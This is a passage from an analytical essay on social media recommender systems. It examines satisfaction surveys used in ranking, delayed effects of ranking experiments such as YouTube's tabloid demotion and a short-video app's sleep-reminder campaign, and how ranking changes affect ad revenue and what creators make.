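1. The platform picks a small random sample of views and asks one question. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. That leaves at most one answer for every 10,000 views.
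2. Analysts correct for who answers. If heavy users are twice as likely to respond, each of their answers gets half the weight.
3. They simplify the answers. On a five-point scale, for example, 4 and 5 might count as yes and 1 and 2 as no, with 3 left out.
4. They train a model to predict the answer from information available for every view, such as the topic and the predicted chance of a like. The model can then estimate how anyone would have answered about any video.
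5. The ranker uses the estimate to raise or lower the video's score.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give the details of the last step for one system. All of them work at Meta. Their survey asks how likely users are to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they have just seen. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, then

final score = base score + α, if p is above 0.76

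final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and the score stays the same in between. With invented values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.10, one with p = 0.50 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.20 loses 0.09. The middle zone keeps uncertain predictions from disturbing the ranking. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would really get a positive answer. For negative answers below the lower threshold they aimed for 60%, so many of the demotions are mistakes.

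Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks users how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb identified a video as a match, they were right about 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the survey model.

The Reels model takes the main ranker's predictions as inputs. If people who are likely to finish a video tend to say it matches their interests, and people who are likely to comment don't, the model gives more weight to finishing and less to commenting. The survey therefore partly serves to choose better weights for the engagement predictions.

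At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues give survey answers a separate set of parameters, because the few answers would otherwise have little influence on a model trained on billions of clicks. They then train the main ranker on pairs of videos to score the one users called satisfying above the one they called unsatisfying. After training, the main ranker runs without adding a survey prediction to each score.

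### Results of the item-survey tests

For years, YouTube has surveyed people by asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It predicts ratings for everyone and checks the predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data. YouTube says its 2012 switch to watch time cut views by 20%, but it gives no figure for how the surveys affected views.

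Meta and Kuaishou have published results from three systems:

| Survey question | Test | Change in use | Change in satisfaction or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? (Meta) | More than 10 million users | +5.2% total engagement | +5.4% high ratings, −6.8% low ratings, −0.3% rule violations |
| Will you return for more posts like this? (Bakhshi and colleagues) | 14 days | +0.03% sessions, +0.17% like rate | −1.4% reported content, −2.6% "not interested" clicks |
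| Are you satisfied with this video? (Li and colleagues) | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic, two settings | +0.3% to +0.4% time in the app, +0.04% retention | +0.5% to +0.9% satisfied, −0.7% to −1.1% dissatisfied |

Meta's figure of 5.2% is by far the largest, and the hardest to interpret. The company doesn't define total engagement, say how long the test lasted, or give a margin of error. It says retention improved, but not by how much.

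Bakhshi and colleagues report a confidence interval of +0.004% to +0.056% for the change in sessions per user. (The paper calls the changes both percentages and percentage points, but only percentages make sense for sessions.) The best estimate is three extra sessions for every 10,000. The interval excludes even a small loss during those two weeks, and it is hundreds of times narrower than those in the browser-extension experiments. The results table includes only statistically significant changes, and time spent isn't among them, so we can't tell whether people used the platform for longer.

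The evidence for better content is stronger. Reported content fell by 1.36%, with a margin of error of 0.11, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The platform improved quality without losing sessions, at least in the short run.

Li and colleagues found gains in every measure they listed, including a rise of about 2% in forwarded videos. They describe the gains as statistically significant but don't publish margins of error. The seven-day test was too short to show much about retention. They compared their ranker with Kuaishou's existing one, which lacked both the survey data and the extra components, so a more flexible model may account for some of the improvement.

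Kuaishou's survey also appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so a person who closes a disturbing video after three seconds is never asked about it. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying people about skipped videos too.

The gains in use suggest that these feeds had not yet maximised engagement, either because their weights were slightly wrong or because the ranker lacked information that the survey supplied. In Kuaishou's data, people also watched and interacted more with videos they called satisfying, so ranking by satisfaction or by engagement would often favour the same videos. A goal that conflicts with engagement more often would be more likely to reduce it.

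### Is a satisfied user good for society?

Satisfying a user doesn't necessarily benefit society. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it doesn't want to recommend such videos. For news and science, it also relies on human evaluators who judge accuracy and expertise. Similarly, the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues found that sorting tweets by what people wanted to see hardly reduced attacks on the other political side.

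Ranking for what users value can also benefit the public. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook later used the "X" in the corner of each post to predict what people would dislike. This reduced viral inflammatory posts by 8% to 10%, and people were 4.3% more likely to say that posts led to useful political discussion. Many people evidently dislike some of the same posts that worry researchers. The interest survey for Reels had a much smaller effect on rule violations, perhaps because entertaining videos can match someone's interests and still break the rules.

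The size of the overlap depends on how the question is worded. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that people give quite different answers about whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry, and about whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. The scale also matters because most people pick 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube once offered options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to separate good videos from excellent ones.

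The surveys in the table covered the user's own interests, satisfaction and plans, and use went up. Facebook's "bad for the world" survey was about effects on other people, and the strong demotion based on it reduced sessions. The two cases differ in many other ways, including the strength of the change, but they fit the idea that a platform loses more engagement when it ranks for benefits its users don't receive themselves.

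A platform can also choose the question that suits its business. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. Adding answers about whether people would return raised the accuracy of predicting next-day use from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

This doesn't contradict Meta's report that the interest survey increased retention on Reels. A person's answer about one video may do little to predict whether they will return the next day, but a ranker that uses thousands of such answers changes every video they see. Conversely, people who open an app every day out of habit will say they are likely to return no matter what they have just watched, so their answers could predict retention well without identifying the videos that cause it.

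*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may also return to a platform out of compulsion or because they lack alternatives. Returning therefore doesn't prove that the platform is good for them. A survey that helps a ranker bring people back could help it exploit a habit, but reported and unwanted content also fell in the two-week test, which suggests that this wasn't all that happened.

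Companies are also more likely to publish the surveys that worked. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their surveys predicted long-term retention but that others didn't. If a company tests ten questions, none of which affects sessions, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain. This is a concern for the 0.03% rise in sessions, which was only just significant, but not for the much clearer fall in reported content.

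Surveys also have drawbacks, which may explain why few platforms use them to rank content directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* lists inconsistent answers, small samples and the risk of annoying users with interruptions. Pinterest surveys users about whether content is inspiring or relevant, mainly to evaluate new ranking models before launch. It can then reject a model that raises clicks but lowers people's ratings, without predicting a survey answer for every item.

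## Do short tests miss long-run effects on use?

Short tests sometimes get even the direction of a long-run effect wrong. YouTube and Facebook each found that ranking low-quality content lower reduced use at first but increased it later. Few details of these tests are public, though. In another Facebook test, the drop in use was still growing when the test ended.

The last column of the table assumes that a team looks at a change after two weeks and keeps whatever raises use.

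| Change | Early effect | Later effect | Likely decision after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time −0.5% after three weeks | Above the holdout after three months | Drop the demotion |
| Facebook removes quality terms for some users | Impressions +0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years | Remove the terms for everyone |
| YouTube starts ranking by watch time | Views −20% at once | Retention reportedly higher | Depends on whether the team counts views or minutes |
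| Facebook makes the feed partly chronological | Active time −3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended | Keep the old ranking, but underestimate the loss |
| A Chinese video app promotes reminders to sleep | Late-night use +14% in the campaign week | Still +4% eight weeks later | Keep the reminders, although they failed |

### YouTube's tabloid demotion

In 2015 YouTube noticed tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began ranking them lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. They took these figures from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, which quotes Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's work on search and recommendations.

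Goodrow also wrote YouTube's own account in 2021, in which he leaves out the early loss and says that watch time increased by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. Watch time ended up higher in both accounts, but both come from Goodrow, so they don't confirm each other. The early loss and the later gain are also both 0.5%, which is a little odd. Neither account gives a margin of error, and the 0.5% gain could be an average over the period or the level at the end.

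A simple curve can produce both figures. Suppose that the demotion immediately cuts watch time by 1.4%, and that people gradually come to expect better recommendations, which eventually adds 2.3%. If half of that learning happens in the first 30 days, then after t days

change in watch time (%) = −1.4 + 2.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

This curve gives −0.5% after three weeks and +0.5% after two and a half months. It crosses zero around day 41 and eventually reaches +0.9%. A two-week test would have found an average loss of 1.1%, which is larger than the eventual gain. Many other curves fit the two points equally well, so this shows only that learning at an ordinary speed could turn an early loss into a later gain.

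### Facebook's group with fewer quality terms

Facebook ran the reverse comparison, removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users while everyone else kept them. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", which are websites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, the group without the terms was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

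According to Cunningham and colleagues, the one-month figure comes from a leaked 2019 document and the two-year result from Jeff Horwitz's book on Facebook. They don't give the size of the later loss, which matters a lot for judging the terms. A loss of 0.1% after two years would barely make up for the impressions lost earlier because of the terms, while a loss of 5% would make the terms one of the most worthwhile parts of the ranking.

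It is also unclear when the direction changed. An ordinary holdout of 6 to 12 months would have detected a change in the third month, but if the change came in the twentieth, that holdout would have supported the wrong decision too. Facebook may also have added new quality terms to the main feed during those two years. If so, the gap between the two feeds grew, and part of the later difference reflects the newer terms.

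Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, two of the researchers who described the test, in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Iyer, who had worked at Meta, said it is hard to persuade a team that a change that hurts its current metrics will be good in two years, especially as nobody can know in advance which changes will do this. (In the interview he swaps the short-run and long-run effects of removing the terms, but his argument only makes sense in the order given here.) Stray added that companies don't share such results with one another. A smaller platform that has never run a two-year test may therefore not know that the effect can reverse.

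### YouTube's switch to watch time

YouTube's decision in 2012 to rank by watch time as well as clicks is often cited as another early loss followed by a long-run gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's post for both the early fall in clicks and the later rise in retention, but Goodrow reports only the early loss, an immediate 20% fall in views. The post doesn't mention retention, only that YouTube thought it more important to give viewers value.

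The other evidence is YouTube's growth. Corby-Tuech writes in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post based on Doerr's book, that the new recommender launched in March 2012. Later that year YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, ten times the level at the time, and the company reached it in October 2016, growing nearly 80% a year. But there was no control group, and the whole company spent those four years working towards the goal, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the ranking change.

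The early loss may also have come from the choice of measure rather than the length of the test. If views fall by 20% while the average view becomes 30% longer, total watch time rises by 4% on the first day (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A team running a two-week test would then have rejected the change if it counted views but approved it if it counted minutes.

Watch time is a form of engagement, not a societal goal. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time", partly to answer criticism that the service was addictive and socially corrosive.

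### Sending fewer notifications

It is clearer why an effect might reverse with notifications. Each one may bring someone back today but also lead them to turn notifications off for good.

In this invented example, a user is active 3.0 days a week with five notifications a week and 3.2 days with ten. A user who turns notifications off is active 2 days a week. Each week, 1% of users who get five turn them off, as do 3% of those who get ten.

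| Weeks since the change | Active days with ten a week | Active days with five a week | Effect of sending fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.13 | 2.98 | −5% |
| 9 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0% |
| 26 | 2.54 | 2.77 | +9% |

In this example a two-week test would favour ten notifications, and the platform would regret it after about nine weeks.

*Push Notifications*, Yan's review of how companies choose what to send, describes how Pinterest built a similar calculation into its system. Pinterest randomly gave users different weekly limits on notifications, recorded who unsubscribed, and measured how active those people were in the fifth week after unsubscribing. With limits based on these data, Pinterest sent 6% to 24% fewer notifications, and engagement on the site rose by 1% to 3%.

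Some of that gain came from sending notifications to different people. Pinterest sent fewer emails to its most active users, and the number of them who visited didn't fall significantly. It sent more to occasional users, who then visited more often. So the result doesn't show that sending everyone fewer notifications increases use.

Twitter waited two months before measuring the effect of a limit on notifications, because people might respond to frequent ones at first and later stop noticing them. Its new limits raised daily active users by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android, without a significant fall in the number of people who accepted notifications. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram began choosing notifications by how much each was likely to change a user's behaviour, not just by how likely the user was to click, and then sent far fewer with no decline in engagement.

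These results show that companies can gain by looking beyond the immediate response, but they are weaker evidence about feeds. An annoyed user can switch off notifications in seconds and may never switch them on again, but can only respond to an annoying feed by using it less or leaving.

### A loss that kept growing

Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook's 2018 test of a partly chronological feed had reduced active time by 3% after ten days, and that the loss was still growing when the experiment ended.

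A two-week test would have found the right direction of the effect but could have badly underestimated its size. Platform staff estimated that, for daily users, half of the effect appears in about a month. If that is right, a 3% loss on day ten implies an eventual loss of about 15%, while the average loss over the first two weeks would be 2%.

The 15% is a rough extrapolation from a single data point. A large eventual loss is still plausible, because Facebook's fully chronological feed in 2020 reduced active time by 21% over three months. People may not realise on the first day that a feed has become less interesting. They find out over several visits, and then open the app less.

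So a longer test doesn't always favour the societal goal. If a civility term removes posts that people come back for, the drop in engagement could grow in the same way.

### The reminders that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on delayed effects. It studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. The app recruited 28 celebrities to record videos, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

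The app ran the campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. For those users, it added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder video between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee one, and it stopped once the user had been served a reminder. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from each group who had used the app on the first day.

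In the treatment group, 18.5% of people received a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranker doesn't select, didn't change.

The effect continued after the app removed the bonus. The table uses weekly totals for each person, which give slightly different figures for the campaign week. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

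| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | +2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
| 1 week after | +6.9% (5.1 to 8.8) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 3 weeks after | +6.0% (4.2 to 7.8) | +1.0% (0.1 to 1.9) |
| 6 weeks after | +4.8% (3.0 to 6.6) | +0.9% (−0.1 to 1.8) |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | +0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The lasting rise in late-night use is well established, but the one in total use is less certain because most of its intervals after the campaign week include zero or come very close to it.

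A team that looked only at engagement would have called the campaign a success, even though it did the opposite of what the app had promised the public. The only sign that the reminders worked as intended for some people is weak. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

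### Did the ranker learn from the reminders?

Luo and colleagues think the reminders improved the ranker's estimates of people's tastes. If a ranker underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus led the ranker to show these people a celebrity, some of them watched, and the ranker updated its estimates.

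In the researchers' model, m is the ranker's estimate of how much a user wants a kind of content, θ is the true value, and ω is the weight of the new data, from 0 to 1:

new estimate = m + ω × (θ − m)

The platform changes the user's feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold, because updating uses resources. Suppose m is 0.02, θ is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.02. Ordinary use reveals little about a topic the user rarely sees, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate then moves by 0.008 and the feed stays the same. If the reaction to a reminder raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.04 and the feed changes. It stays changed after the campaign, because nothing moves the ranker's estimate back.

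The main evidence for this account is that feeds changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the videos recommended to the treatment group than to the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share of car videos fell by 1.8% and the share of book videos by 2.4%. Topics generally gained more if people who liked celebrity content had also tended to see them before the campaign.

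Novelty doesn't explain this pattern well. If the reminders had worked only by surprising people, the effect should have disappeared soon after the reminders stopped. About half of it did within a week, so novelty may have played some part, but the rest faded over two months.

The appeal of the celebrities is harder to rule out. The reminders might have worked as advertisements for celebrity content, but people became slightly more likely to watch recommended videos on almost every topic, with no clear link to celebrities. The reminders might instead have made people fonder of the whole app, but then live streams should probably have gained viewers too.

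Some results fit the researchers' account poorly. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than that of games or anime. If the ranker had detected a hidden taste for celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain the most.

A simpler explanation for the new mix of topics is that people were using the app at different hours. The ranker uses the time of day, so if it tends to recommend games and anime at 2 a.m., people who stay up later will see more of both, even if the ranker has learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

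Habit could then account for much of the persistence. Someone who stays up late for a week may find it harder to fall asleep early the next week. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns without reshaping their feeds across 38 topics. But if feeds differ by hour, a habit of staying up late could make people repeat those patterns and also reshape their feeds.

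The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the ranker's predictions would be least certain for them. The share of celebrity videos did rise most in the middle groups, by up to 1.7%, and hardly changed among those who had seen the most. But the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

The size of the effect is puzzling under any explanation. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign among people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus. Each of them received at most one boosted video, out of roughly 3,200 that a typical user is served in eight days. One video can't fill that much time, so the ranker's output or the users' behaviour must have changed within days. The app's operator could find out which by repeating the campaign and deleting reactions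 to the reminders from the ranker's training data for a random half of the treatment group. The effect should be much smaller in that half if retraining caused it.

Whatever the cause, the effects of a test can outlast it. If the app had put the same people into a new experiment in May, they would have started with different feeds and later bedtimes. Random assignment would spread them evenly between the new groups, but the old ranking would no longer give them quite the same experience as before.

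### Four reasons an effect changes over time

User learning, habit, novelty and retraining can make the effect of a ranking change grow, shrink or reverse. Suppose a platform demotes clickbait and people click less at first.

| Mechanism | What happens | Path of the effect | If the platform restores the old ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| User learning | People are disappointed less often and trust the feed more | The loss shrinks over weeks or months and may become a gain | The gain lasts until people lose trust again |
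| Habit | People who open the app less this week are less likely to open it next week | The loss grows | Use recovers slowly |
| Novelty | People react to the change itself | The reaction fades, leaving the lasting effect | People may briefly react again |
| Retraining | The ranker learns from what people now click on | The loss shrinks or grows once the ranker updates | Feeds still differ until the ranker relearns |

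User learning fits the reversals at YouTube and Facebook best, because it takes time to win back people who have lost trust in a feed. Habit alone can't turn a loss into a gain. Novelty could do so if people disliked the change at first, but few users would notice a slight drop in tabloid videos.

Retraining could also explain the reversals. The ranker is trained to treat a click on a misleading headline as a sign that the user likes the topic, when the user may only have been fooled. With fewer such clicks in its training data, the ranker might gradually make better recommendations. Neither company has published the data needed to distinguish this from user learning, such as whether people became more willing to click on the same posts.

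The loss in use from Facebook's partly chronological feed grew over time. Either habit or user learning could explain this, since people can also learn that a feed has become worse. In the six-week experiment that hid toxic posts, the loss stayed steady, which shows no sign of either effect, but six weeks may have been too short for one to appear.

Platforms can separate some of these mechanisms. New users have no old feed to compare with, so an effect that appears only among existing users is probably due to novelty or to expectations formed earlier. On a personalised feed, giving both groups the same ranking again, as Google did with search ads, can't separate user learning from the effects of retraining the ranker. Freezing the ranker's data on a small sample of users would help, but their recommendations would slowly go out of date.

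### Does quality pay in the end?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that giving weight to quality often significantly increases long-term retention. Most of the public evidence they list is that large platforms use quality measures. This is weak support because, as they note, platforms also use these measures to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, or for ethical reasons. Only two items on their list, YouTube's tabloid demotion and Facebook's group with fewer quality terms, track the effect on use over time.

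Those two tests are valuable because both had control groups and both found a reversal. It's unlikely that both reversals were due to chance, given how many users each company could include. But without margins of error or the size of Facebook's later loss, nobody outside the companies can check this.

We also don't know how many other demotions caused a lasting drop in use, because a platform that sees a 0.5% drop after two weeks will usually stop the test. Even if use recovered in every published long test, we wouldn't know how often it recovers after demotions in general.

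YouTube also cites its later work on "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories that don't quite break its rules, as evidence that responsibility is good for business. After it began demoting these videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That is a large gain for the societal goal, but YouTube doesn't say what happened to total watch time. It argues that most viewers don't want such videos and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. If so, the demotion did little harm to the business from the start, rather than causing a loss that later turned into a gain.

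The kind of content a platform reduces matters more than the number of success stories. Clickbait, ad farms and many tabloid videos disappoint the people who click on them, so those people have a reason to use the platform more when it shows less of that content. People who enjoy partisan insults have no such reason to use it more when it shows fewer insults.

For hostile and toxic posts, no public test has shown an early loss in use turning into a gain, but none has run long enough to rule it out. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested bridging rankers for about five months and found no clear change in total time, but Facebook's reversal could have taken up to two years. A platform that expects use to recover after it adds a civility term is therefore relying on evidence about clickbait.

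## What would a platform-wide change do to revenue?

A 1% fall in active time may not reduce revenue at all if advertisers pay a little more for each ad, or it may reduce revenue by several percent if the lost users are the ones advertisers most want. Ordinary tests miss much of this, because creators, advertisers and rival platforms respond only when the ranking changes for everyone.

### From minutes to money

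For a platform that lives on advertising, as Meta does for over 97% of its revenue,

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Take an invented platform with 100 million daily users.

| Case | Minutes per user | Ads per minute | Price per 1,000 ads | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20.00 | 0.500 | $5.00 | $5.00 million |
| Time falls 1% | 19.80 | 0.500 | $5.00 | $4.95 million |
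| Time falls 1%, ad price rises 1.5% | 19.80 | 0.500 | $5.08 | $5.02 million |
| Time falls 1%, ads per minute rise 1.2% | 19.78 | 0.506 | $5.00 | $5.00 million |
| Time falls 1%, ads seen fall 3%, ad price rises 1.5% | 19.80 | 0.490 | $5.08 | $4.92 million |

In the third and fourth rows, a small rise in ad price or in the number of ads makes up for the lost time. The fourth row includes a further small drop in time because people dislike the extra ads. In the last row, the same price rise isn't enough because people also scroll less. That case is realistic, since in the experiment that hid toxic posts, the number of ads on Facebook fell about three times as much as active time.

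The effect on revenue also depends on which users spend less time on the platform. In early 2022, Facebook earned $3.18 a month from its average user but $16.10 from users in the United States and Canada, according to company figures cited in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025). If users everywhere spent equal time on Facebook, a 1% fall in total time that came entirely from those two countries would reduce revenue by about 5%.

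### How far would ad prices rise?

Platforms sell ads by auction, so prices tend to rise when there are fewer ads to sell. The size of the rise depends on the elasticity of advertisers' demand, η, which is the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price goes up by 1%. If the number of ads falls by 1%, then

change in revenue (%) ≈ −(1 − 1/η)

With η = 1, the price rises by 1% and revenue stays the same. With η = 2, revenue falls by 0.5%, and with η = 10 it falls by 0.9%. η is high when advertisers can easily move their money to another platform.

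Katz and Allcott (2025) provide some evidence in *Digital Media Mergers* that extra ads are worth less than the first ones. They ran week-long campaigns on Facebook and Instagram for 15 products, aimed at 120 audiences of about 1,300 people each. Some audiences got one campaign and others got two identical ones. People clicked on the duplicated ads 28% less often. Advertisers should therefore be willing to pay more per ad when a platform shows each person fewer of them.

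Nobody has published a direct measurement of η for a large social network. Katz and Allcott infer it from the number of ads Meta shows, assuming that Meta chooses the most profitable number. If showing more ads barely reduces the time people spend on the network, Meta must have another reason not to show more, most likely that doing so would lower ad prices.

### Do more ads drive people away?

A platform can also make up for a drop in time spent on it by showing more ads per minute, as long as users tolerate them, and three analyses suggest they mostly do.

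For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. After six weeks of recording, the extension began hiding ads from 413 of them, while 414 others kept theirs. (The rest were in a separate test of ad targeting.) For the group with hidden ads, the share of ads in what they saw fell by 82%. Over the next six weeks, this group saw 9% more posts and comments and spent 6% more time on the site, or 0.65 minutes a day. The rise in time wasn't statistically significant, and it was about the same size after 19 weeks.

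These figures imply that 1% more ads would reduce time spent by about 0.07%. In another analysis that gives less weight to extreme values, the loss is 0.16%.

Facebook's own experiment is far larger and longer. Since 2013 it has kept ads out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of users, assigned to the group when they opened their accounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who see ads spend 9.4% less time on Facebook than this group. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) used the same experiment and estimated the difference at 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 on Instagram. They also estimated that 1% more ads would reduce time spent by 0.09% on Facebook and 0.04% on Instagram.

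Five of the seven researchers on the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked for Meta during the research, and Goodman and colleagues worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case. But the university-led experiment with the browser extension gave similar results without Meta's data.

In that experiment, ads made up about 128 of every 1,000 items in the average Facebook feed. To offset a 1% fall in time spent, Facebook would need to raise that to about 129.5, a difference few users would notice.

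Users might still be worse off in this way because of the societal goal, and the evidence on how much they mind ads conflicts. Goodman and colleagues infer from the lost time that Facebook's ads bother users as much as a charge of $0.70 a day, or about $21 a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 53,083 people money to leave Facebook for a month. The median was $31.95 among people who saw no ads and $31.04 among those who did, and the study would usually have detected a difference of $3.18. The first estimate is an average and the second compares medians, which may explain part of the gap. Ads may also reduce time on Facebook by sending people to other sites, even if people don't mind the ads.

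The experiment on ad targeting suggests that short tests of revenue can be unreliable. For one group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for someone else. This had no clear effect on time spent on the site in the first six weeks, but reduced it by 13% over the full 19 weeks. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, argue that people take a while to notice a change in ads and even longer to adjust their habits. The 13% drop is surprisingly large compared with the 6% increase from removing most ads, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did not cluster their standard errors by person, so the true effect may well be smaller.

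### The worse feed that earned more

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from leaked documents. According to the passages quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*, these users hid 50% more posts and engaged much less. They also saw twice as many posts from Pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented. But they scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more ads, and Facebook made more money.

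The passages give no figure for the gain in revenue, which may come from the 2018 test in which active time fell by 3% after ten days. If so, ads per minute must have risen by more than 3%, perhaps because people spent less time on videos and comments and more time scrolling past posts.

A short test doesn't show how switching off the ranking would affect long-term profit, so it doesn't support the Techdirt writer's suggestion that a company interested only in profit would have done so. If a worse feed raised ad revenue per user by 5% but drove away 1% of users each month, revenue would return to its starting level after about five months and keep falling. Cunningham reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more over the long run than people with chronological ones, so Facebook had good reason to distrust the early gain.

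A short test can also overstate the revenue loss. A ranking that helps people find what they want sooner may show them fewer ads at first but keep more people on the platform for years.

### Do advertisers pay more for a better feed?

People usually cite X, where quarterly advertising revenue has fallen by 66%. It took in $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the $1.076 billion Twitter reported in its last quarter as a public company in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026).

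Advertisers may have left X because of the content next to their ads, but there are many other possible reasons. MediaPost points out that Elon Musk also renamed the platform, abandoned most of its work on keeping ads away from offensive posts, publicly insulted advertisers and sued some of the largest. X may also have lost some of the users whom advertisers valued.

The average price of a thousand ad impressions on X was 27% higher in 2024 than before Musk took over, so prices alone would have been a misleading measure of the damage to revenue. If the price was still that high in 2026, X must have been selling only about a quarter as many impressions as Twitter did in 2022.

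Even if hostile content caused only a tenth of the fall, that would be nearly 7% of revenue, far more than a 1% loss of time. But this compares a modest ranking change with a company-wide policy reversal, so a platform that already has ordinary safeguards can't expect to gain 7% by adding a civility term.

Experiments provide very little evidence about platform-wide revenue. Readers of the Japanese news app responded better to ads when the app recommended only high-quality articles. That should eventually make the ads worth more, but it doesn't show what advertisers would pay. YouTube has not published a test of how much revenue it loses when advertisers avoid borderline videos. The $440 estimate for hiding toxic posts assumed fixed ad prices.

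A normal A/B test couldn't measure how a platform-wide change would affect revenue. An advertiser that dislikes the content on a platform withdraws its whole budget, which lowers revenue from both the treatment and control groups. If the platform shows a cleaner feed to 1% of its users, the advertiser won't notice and has no reason to come back. The test will then show no effect on ad prices, even if cleaning up the feed for everyone would raise them. A platform could learn more by changing the feed for entire countries, but advertisers often plan across countries, and with so few countries to compare, only a large effect would be detectable.

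### Creators change what they make

Creators also respond to the size of their total audience on the platform. If a new ranking halves a publisher's reach among 1% of users, the publisher loses only 0.5% of its audience and will carry on as before. If the ranking applies to everyone, the publisher loses half its audience and has to change its posts or give up.

Publishers and political parties seem to have reacted this way to Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which rewarded comments and reshares. Hagey and Horwitz report that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated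 that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

All these people had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, and that of the right-wing site Breitbart fell 46%. There was no control group, and some parties might have become more negative anyway. Still, the Polish team was admitting something unflattering about itself, and the complaints came from both parties and publishers in several countries.

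*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) explains how such reactions could undermine ranking by engagement even for a platform that wants only engagement. In the paper's model, creators choose how much to invest in quality and how much to rely on tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement among people who view the post, but tricks make the post worse for them, so some people will skip it. For each user, the platform picks the top-scoring post that they would be willing to view.

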